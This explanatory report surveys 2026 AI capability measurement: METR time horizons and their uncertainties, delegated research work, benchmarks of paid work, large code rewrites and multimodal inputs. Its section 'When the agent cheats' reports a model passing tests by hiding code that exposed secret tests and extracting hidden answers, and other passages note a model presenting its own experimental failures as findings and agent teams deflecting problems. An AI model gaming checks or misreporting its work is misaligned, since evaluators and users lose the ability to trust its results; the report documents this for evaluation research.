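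The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both figures from the news site The Information, which named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models. "About a working week" is a loose measurement, but it's close to what the earlier trend would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra was out by September. Over that period, doubling every 3.6 months would turn 12 hours into 46, compared with only 24 at the original seven-month rate.

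A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR had calculated in January for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the update is evidence that the faster pace continued, but not that it increased again. (Some coverage of the update gives four months as the doubling time in the original chart. The original figure was seven months, and four is closer to the revised estimate for models since 2023.)

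Results were much weaker on the tasks that require judgement. In one of them, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, the kind of work its own researchers do. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models have still improved at evaluation design. A year ago METR rated their performance as "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". That rating is a bit hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps the bar is a standard of competent work, and a competent design can still be one METR wouldn't want to run. Faisal gives a harsher account, in which no model clears the bar on work that needs judgement.

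One explanation for the gap is that developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks whose answers can be verified, such as those in programming and mathematics. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows the same pattern. It finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

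The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. That seems right, because establishing a trend requires scores on many tasks, and experts must spend time on each score.

### How firm is a twelve-hour horizon?

METR has examined its own estimates more thoroughly than most of its critics have. It used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example because that model was then closest to the upper limit of what its task suite could measure.

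Some of the uncertainty comes from the curve fitted to the results. METR recalculated the horizons for Opus 4.6 after counting every failure on a task of under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change only raises the model's success rate, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

The reason is that the curve has only two parameters. A steep curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a two-minute task. Real models occasionally do, and a handful of such failures is enough to make a steep curve fit the data poorly. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, which shortens the 80 per cent horizon and lengthens the 50 per cent horizon, and there are too few very long tasks to offset the lengthening. So a model can get a longer 50 per cent horizon by failing a few easy tasks.

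The flat curve also explains why the 80 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon. For GPT-5, the ratio was closer to a fifth.

Until March 2026, METR inadvertently made the problem worse by including a penalty on steep slopes in its fitting procedure, which flattened every curve a little more. Removing the penalty lowered the estimated 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

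METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length, including the Weibull curve that Hamilton had used and several methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 per cent success and 2 at 80 per cent. To choose between them, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each method predicted the missing results. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

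The choice of tasks matters more, and METR considers it the largest source of uncertainty. When METR kept only the private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models, the horizon changed by only 5 to 10 per cent.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On one of its tasks, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, and on three others success rose from between 25 and 50 per cent to between 86 and 100. These tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at, so it is plausible that the difference came from this skill rather than from training on the public tasks. Even so, there is some reason to doubt the measure if four tasks out of 228 can add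 several hours to a model's horizon.

### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each task's length as exact, but the lengths are uncertain. When METR compared people who had done the same task, it found that 80 per cent of individual times were within about a factor of three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, which cover most of the long tasks, the factor was four.

Random errors of this size probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models rather than cancelling out. The tasks at the top of the list are there partly because they are long and partly because somebody overestimated their length, so they are probably shorter than they look. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons rose and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, and 5 hours 20 minutes with the private tasks alone.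 METR warns against taking these figures too seriously. In its simulations, adding noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

A cruder test was to cap every task at eight hours. This lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 per cent, and some stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates of a few very long tasks can't be the main reason for the high figures.

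METR's estimates are also biased in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, and people who give up or run out of time would usually have needed longer than those who finished. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these failed attempts and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent, which would raise a 12-hour horizon to roughly 15 to 18 hours.

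When ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis, the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14 per cent. If METR's contractors were all unusually fast, or all unusually slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version. This is unsurprising because if every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible error of this kind. More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and progress on them too slow. Outsiders can't test this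 without more data from METR.

Most of these errors matter less for forecasts than they seem to. If horizons double every four months, a twofold error in the horizon shifts a forecast by four months. The errors matter a lot to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model with a particular day's work.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

A straight line on METR's chart means the horizon grows by a constant factor in each period. Capability would also be growing steadily only if each doubling of task length were an equally large step for the models.

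METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. He replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that bends to fit the data, and combined it with item-response theory, the exam-marking method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

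The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one, so increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version also predicted held-out results better than the standard method did.

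GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so models crossed the flat stretch in those two years. Some of the growth in that period probably took little improvement in ability. But the fast growth since then has all been above 30 minutes, where the relationship is close to linear again, so the flat stretch can't explain it.

Lewis (2026) makes a more general version of the objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no interval scale, which is a scale on which every step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Whether progress counts as "exponential" then depends on what one plots. This is correct, and it's a good reason not to say that a model with a 40-hour horizon is ten times as capable as one with a 4-hour horizon. The horizon is still worth knowing in its own right, because an employer who wants to hand over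 a 40-hour job cares whether the agent can finish it.

### When the agent cheats

A more practical problem is that models increasingly pass the test without doing the task. In June 2026 METR published the results of its pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one case, code that the model hid in its intermediate submissions revealed the task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

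METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It is less clear how to score those runs. Evaluators can count them as failures because the model didn't do the work, drop them because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, or count them as successes, which rewards the cheating. METR reported that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was detected and treated.

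Suppose, for example, that a model passes 60 of 100 runs on eight-hour tasks, and reviewers then find that 20 of those passes were cheats. If the cheats count as failures, the success rate drops to 40 per cent, and the 50 per cent horizon falls from above eight hours to below it. If reviewers exclude those runs instead, the model has passed 40 of the remaining 80, which puts the horizon at exactly eight hours.

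The rate of cheating isn't a fixed property of the model either. METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold can influence it. And reviewers can reject only the cheating that they find, so a model that hides its exploits better would get a longer horizon. (METR did this evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.)

### What METR says a horizon does not mean

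METR's estimate of a model's time horizon applies to the kind of tasks it tests, which are mostly technical. Partly for this reason, and partly because its human times come from people who are new to each task, METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job that fills an eight-hour day. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

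Jobs also consist largely of work very unlike METR's tasks. It involves other people, and often no program can score the result. The first paper found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. When METR later had people judge the agents' output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. A colleague might still reject code that passes every test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a similar gap between the tasks its employees give its models and the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

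METR doesn't publish a horizon at a 99 per cent success rate, though it would be more useful to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 per cent, which have been very similar. That is a reasonable guess about how fast the 99 per cent horizon is growing, but it doesn't tell us how long that horizon is.

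METR has limited staff and sometimes skips a release, so its time-horizon chart doesn't include all of the strongest models. In the spring of 2026 it had no published horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If a model is missing from the chart, METR may just not have finished, or started, measuring it.

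## Performance on delegated work and very large software projects

METR's tasks are self-contained, and each has a clear test of success. The tasks people give agents at work are often vaguer, and some turn out to be impossible. OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI published results on this kind of work in the autumn of 2026. Agents did much worse on it than their time horizons would lead one to expect, yet in the same year they rewrote some very large programs.

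### Research tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November on how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These task lengths are OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would need.

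Whether a research task succeeded is often a matter of opinion. According to *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, the company had until then used an AI classifier, working as an agent, to look for a definite outcome to each task, and had excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. This probably makes the agents look slightly better than they were, since a result that nobody can confirm is less likely to be a good one. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series.

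The November figures are also strict in that a task counts as a success only if the agent needed no help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35 per cent would mean that more than 70 per cent of these tasks succeeded with or without help.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of jobs that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. This is a bit surprising, because programming is supposed to be what agents do best. It may be because serving code has to be fast as well as correct and has to fit into a large existing system, while monitoring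 mostly requires noticing trouble and reporting it.

Success rates differ so much between kinds of task that the improvement since March is hard to interpret. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated. If a group of researchers delegated only serving code, then switched 39 per cent of its requests to monitoring, its success rate would rise from 25 to 46 per cent with no improvement in the agents. The September report found that the use of agents for monitoring increased notably between January and August, so some of the gain probably came from better choices about what to delegate. But it would take a very large shift to explain all of the gain, especially on the longer tasks, where the success rate almost tripled.

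An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. If the researcher has to redo every failed task from scratch, delegating saves time whenever explaining the task and checking the result take less than this:

break-even time = success rate × length of the task

| Length of task | Break-even in March | Break-even in October |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 41 minutes | 1 hour 23 minutes |
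| 6 hours | 47 minutes | 2 hours 6 minutes |

Agents fail more of the six-hour tasks, but a researcher can spend longer supervising each one and still save time. The calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure. An unnoticed error in a plausible result can do harm that far outweighs the hours saved.

OpenAI's researchers clearly value agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Agents also seem to have replaced some help from colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments found that fewer people came, and one team stopped holding them. In interviews, though, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about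 "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, grading the results as it would an employee's. The project began in February, when one researcher, Anson Ho, tried to automate some of his tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* counts a task as completed only if Ho would want to use the result in practice. The AI failed every task, including rebuilding the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters.

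In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as Epoch AI's staff do. Each task had a rubric listing what good work should get right, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

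The article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes a further round of tests in November, in which none of the six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models met the lower contractor standard when analysing a data centre.

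A model can average 82 per cent without completing any task because a completed task must satisfy every rubric item. If a rubric has ten items and a model has an independent 82 per cent chance of satisfying each, it satisfies all ten only 14 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent. The same arithmetic makes long tasks hard. Real rubric items aren't independent, however, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly satisfy the easier ones.

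A careful person would often have caught the mistakes on a second look. GPT-6 Astra gave the tested models too few tokens in a pilot experiment, and 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. In the November round, models reused existing research ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using models to check each other.

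The headline result, that no model meets the standard on any task, depends partly on which tasks the test includes. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If the test drops the tasks that models master, the headline result will stay true for longer than it should. The average scores are more informative, though they come from a few tasks at a single employer, which also did the grading.

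### Benchmarks built from paid work

Several benchmarks try to cover more of the economy, but their grading differs so much that their scores aren't comparable. The best known is OpenAI's GDPval. It has about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, in nine sectors that each make up more than 5 per cent of US GDP, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In an example from Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent receives a spreadsheet of prices, must find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns another spreadsheet.

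Expert graders then judge whether the AI's product or a professional's is better, and the main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins. By September 2025 the leading models were approaching parity with the professionals. This is compatible with Epoch AI's results from a year later, because GDPval supplies the brief and the reference files, whereas much of the difficulty at Epoch AI was working out what was wanted. The AI also wins a comparison whenever its product is better than one professional's, even though an employer might reject both.

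The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, made up of complete freelance projects that clients have already paid contractors to do. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the contractor's. A good-looking design fails if one of its files is unusable. An agent could therefore win a large share of comparisons on GDPval but complete very few projects on the Remote Labor Index.

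Vending-Bench scores an agent by how much money its simulated vending business has at the end. Because this requires no human judges, the benchmark is cheap to run and its scores are hard to dispute. But the score doesn't reflect how the agent earned the money, so an agent that deceives its suppliers could outscore an honest one.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven, so a test of frontier models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity, and leaves out industries such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on GDPx despite a weak result in software engineering, but it was 17 points behind Fable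 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks. These two tests of professional work differ so much in their results that it makes little sense to ask which model is best at "real work" without specifying the kind of work.

### How much faster people work

Most agents in the workplace work with a person, so it also matters how much the two can get done together. METR has found this surprisingly difficult to measure. Its first study, which used data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower.

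METR started a second experiment that August with newer tools and more developers, but no longer trusts the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused probably benefited most from the tools, so the study would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how much time they had spent on each task.

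METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by letting every participant use AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

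The experiment is decent evidence that a better model makes people faster, because random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. But it compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group worked than people without AI. The script's running time is also an unusually clear target, and these models do best on work with clear targets. METR would need to repeat the experiment with a less measurable goal before anyone could apply the 1.8 figure to research in general.

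### Naam's objection to benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the companies' internal data to challenge forecasts that extend METR's chart. METR hasn't measured every recent model, so some forecasters estimate the missing horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), based on how ECI scores relate to METR's horizons. Naam compares such estimates with OpenAI's report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80 per cent success, the ECI-based estimate for a matching model is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

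The factors are larger when Naam uses the best model of the day instead of a matching one. For 1 September, the extrapolation gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Twelve minutes sounds absurdly short for agents that finish nearly half of their three-hour tasks. It is roughly what OpenAI's figures imply, however. One can treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and draw a curve of METR's kind through the two success rates:

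| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the fitted curves reach 80 per cent only at task lengths far below the range of the data. Both estimates of that length could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A constant hazard fitted to October's 46 per cent would give 49 minutes, but it would also predict a success rate of 21 per cent on the longer tasks, where agents managed 35 per cent.

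Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew so little between June and October. The table suggests that this depends on which success rate one chooses. Between March and October, the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved, but the 50 per cent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6. That is a doubling about every five months, slower than METR's latest 3.6 months but still fast. (The change in what researchers delegated affects both rows.)

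Critics have objected that ECI may be a poor way to estimate models' horizons. The objection has some merit. Horizons grow exponentially, so a modest error in an ECI score can become a large error in hours, and Epoch AI's own test found a 17-point gap between two models that ECI ranks about equal. But the gap in horizons also appears without ECI. METR's November update puts the best models' horizon at about a working week, some 18 times the 50 per cent horizon in the table. That comparison is crude, since OpenAI's researchers used a mixture of models.

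Another objection is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed or to make a bad idea work. Impossible tasks shorten the measured horizon most at high success rates. If more than a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80 per cent horizon. If 15 per cent of OpenAI's tasks were impossible at every length, the October horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 34 minutes instead of 16.

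That correction is large, but still far too small. Naam's factor of 33 corresponds to a benchmark horizon of about six and a half hours if the internal horizon is again 12 minutes. An agent with that horizon should complete at least 80 per cent of tasks near the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band. Raising OpenAI's 35 per cent to 80 would require assuming that 56 per cent of the tasks were impossible.

 

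A more serious gap in Naam's argument is the lack of a human baseline. Nobody knows how many of these tasks OpenAI's own researchers would have completed in the estimated time. People also succeed less often on longer tasks. In the METR data that Ord analysed, they completed only about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a person's 80 per cent horizon would also look very short.

Naam's critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, though outsiders can't really test this. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Because of that definition, and because some of the ratings come from Claude itself, the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

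METR saw internal evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible, and he has a point, since Anthropic can't expect much credit for a lead that it won't let anyone describe.

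METR's newer results narrow the disagreement. Kinniment and colleagues found that performance on METR's costlier tasks was closer to OpenAI's internal data. This supports Naam's view that cheap, easily scored tasks make agents look better than they are at messy work, and suggests that better benchmarks can close some of the gap. Naam has made a good case that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job an agent can do unaided at a real company. His critics have shown that the exact factors of 33 and 41 are fragile, but they haven't explained away a difference of ten times or more. The claim that progress is slow is much weaker, because success on the longer tasks has risen quickly.

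### Rewriting very large programs

Some of the largest jobs that agents have finished would take people far longer than a week. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines of Zig, so they ported nearly 49,000 lines a day.

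GitHub, the code-hosting company, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

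A year of a team's work is thousands of hours, so these projects are far longer than any time horizon on METR's chart. They were possible because they were rewrites, so a working version of the program already existed. Most software projects involve long arguments about what the program should do, but in a rewrite the old program already defines that. An agent can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs, and any difference is either a mistake or a deliberate change.

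Existing tests help for the same reason. A test that checks a program's outward behaviour still works after the code is rewritten in another language. If agents make one mistake per thousand lines in a program of 535,000 lines, they make 535 mistakes, and without tests nobody would know where to look for them. If tests expose 99 per cent of the mistakes and the agents fix those, about five remain. Each failed test also gives an agent a small, well-defined job, and many agents can work on these jobs at once. The old version can stay in use until the new one is ready, so few mistakes before then are irreversible.

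None of this helps much with a program that doesn't exist yet, or with behaviour that the tests don't cover. Both projects also had an experienced engineer in charge, so they don't show what agents would have done alone. Engineers are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned, so two successes can't establish a success rate.

Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark is a more controlled version of the same kind of job. An agent has to rebuild an existing program that it can run without seeing the source code, and tests check whether the new program behaves like the original. The agent therefore can't translate the source line by line, as it could in a port like Bun's. Every model also attempts the same programs under the same rules, and its failures are counted. Because the agent can still compare its work with the original program, a high score is evidence that it can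 build to a precise specification, but not that it can decide what to build.

Large projects often use teams of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

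## Understanding images, documents, video and sound

The programs that agents rewrote in 2026 are text, and so are most of METR's tasks. Engineers, doctors and accountants also work from drawings, scans and charts. If an agent misreads one dimension on a drawing, its result can be useless even if it carries out every later step correctly.

### How an image becomes tokens

A language model turns each text token into a vector (a list of numbers) by looking it up in a table, and then calculates with the vectors. To read an image, it needs vectors of the same kind.

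The usual method starts by cutting the image into a grid of small squares called patches. A patch 14 pixels wide and 14 high, for example, with three colour values per pixel, contains 588 numbers. A neural network called an encoder turns each patch's numbers into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. The encoder's layers then combine information from different patches, so the vector for a patch containing black ink can reflect that the ink is part of a letter or a chart's axis. Many designs merge each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches to save compute. A small connecting network converts the resulting vectors to the size the language model uses, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the question.

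An A4 page scanned at about 100 dots per inch is roughly 840 pixels wide and 1,176 high:

patches = (840 / 14) × (1,176 / 14) = 60 × 84 = 5,040

image tokens = 5,040 / 4 = 1,260

If the page contains 500 words, its text alone would take around 670 tokens, so the image takes about twice as many. Encoders differ between companies, and actual counts can be several times higher or lower.

Halving the width and height cuts the page to 315 tokens but loses small details. A lower-case letter in ten-point type shrinks from about seven pixels tall to three or four. A decimal point becomes smaller than a pixel, so the model can only use context to tell 1.5 from 15.

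Details can also get lost at full resolution. Each merged token summarises 2,352 colour values, and developers often train encoders to match pictures with their captions. Captions rarely include details such as how many books are on a shelf or which of two crossing wires goes to a lamp. This may partly explain why models that could discuss a painting had trouble counting.

### Video and sound

Models generally treat a video as a series of still images. Gemini 2.5, Google's flagship in 2025, samples one frame per second by default and uses 258 tokens for each frame, plus 32 tokens for each second of sound. It also has a low-resolution setting with 66 tokens per frame. Ten minutes of video then works out as follows:

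| Sampling | Image tokens | Sound tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame per second, 258 tokens each | 154,800 | 19,200 | 174,000 |
| One frame per second, 66 tokens each | 39,600 | 19,200 | 58,800 |
| One frame every ten seconds, 258 tokens each | 15,480 | 19,200 | 34,680 |

A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 7 × 10^16 FLOP to read the 174,000 tokens, not counting attention. At that length, attention probably needs more compute than the rest of the network.

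Using fewer tokens per frame blurs subtitles and faces, while using fewer frames can miss events. If an event lasts two seconds and the model sees one frame every ten seconds, there is a 20 per cent chance that any frame shows it. Even one frame per second is too slow to follow a golf swing or a card trick.

*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could process up to three hours of video. That much video takes 2.8 million image tokens at 258 tokens per frame, far more than the model's context window of about a million, but only 713,000 at 66 tokens per frame. The three-hour figure therefore depends on the lower-detail setting, and it doesn't measure how much of the video the model understands, only how much fits in the window.

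Software usually converts a sound recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. An encoder then turns short slices of the spectrogram into vectors, much as it would with patches of an image. Alternatively, software can transcribe the speech and give the model only the text. Ten minutes of someone talking at 150 words per minute takes about 2,000 text tokens, roughly a tenth of the 19,200 tokens needed to encode the same recording as sound. But a transcript omits tone of voice and any sound that isn't speech, so it wouldn't include the noise of a rattling engine that a user wants to diagnose.

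Frontier models differ in the inputs they accept. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists text and images as the model's inputs and text as its only output. To follow a film, the model needs a scaffold that selects frames and transcribes the speech, so its result would depend partly on how well the scaffold does this.

### Training on everything at once

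A cheap way to build a multimodal model is to attach an encoder to a finished language model. Developers train a network that connects the two, and often the language model as well, on images paired with text. Almost all of the language model's knowledge comes from its earlier training on text, and the model may rely on that knowledge when an image contradicts it.

The other approach is to train on text, images and sometimes sound from the start, as Google says it does with Gemini. Such "native" models can still contain an encoder, so the difference lies mainly in the training. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in a separate image encoder over feeding image patches straight into the main network. Their models were small by frontier standards, and all of them learned from images and text from the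 start, so the study doesn't settle how much a model loses when its developers add vision late.

### What the tests ask, and which are used up

The best-known test of visual knowledge is MMMU, a set of college-level questions with figures. A question might show a circuit diagram and ask for the current through one resistor. MMMU-Pro is a harder version in which fewer of the questions can be answered by guessing. CharXiv uses charts from scientific papers. Its reasoning questions require comparing several parts of a chart, for example to find which curve falls most steeply after a certain point.

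Video-MME contains multiple-choice questions about videos of up to an hour, such as how many times something happens. Video-MMMU tests models on lectures. For instance, a model may have to watch a lecture on a mathematical method and then apply the method to a new problem.

Other benchmarks test basic visual perception and require little knowledge. BabyVision includes puzzles that involve following a line through a tangle to find where it ends. VSI-Bench uses videos of a walk through a room and tests, for example, whether a model can tell if the sofa would be to the left of someone standing at the stove and facing the television.

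| Test | People | A leading model | Date of model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 76–89% | 89.3% (Claude Fable 5) | June 2026 |
| MMMU-Pro | 73–85% (estimated) | 81.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) | November 2025 |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 80.5% | 81.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) | November 2025 |
| Video-MMMU | 74.4% | 87.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) | November 2025 |
| BabyVision | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | January 2026 |
| VSI-Bench | 79% | 45% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | December 2024 |

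MMMU is saturated. The score of 89.3 per cent comes from an independent evaluation, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), and is slightly higher than that of the best group of human experts. The next three tests are saturated or nearly so, since a model from 2025 had already reached the human range on each. Video-MME is similar, as Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 85 per cent on it in 2025.

Developers seem to agree. The multimodal chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers newer tests such as Chartography, BenchCAD and GDP.pdf. The card has no section on the older MMMU-Pro, CharXiv or Video-MME.

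The low scores on BabyVision and VSI-Bench show real gaps, but in models that Google has since replaced, so they are weak evidence about Gemini 4. The same caution applies to ZeroBench, on which every model scored zero when the benchmark came out in February 2025. Each of its 100 questions combines several steps, such as reading labels, counting objects and adding up the results. One misread part is enough to make the final answer wrong, so the zeros overstated the models' weakness.

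Skill on long tasks and skill with images have not advanced together. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon, the longest METR had measured by then. Yet Anthropic (2026) reported that the model scored 70.6 per cent on MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding, ten points below Gemini 3 Pro's score three months earlier. By the summer, Claude Opus 5 led all other models on the test, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

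### Newer tests with realistic files

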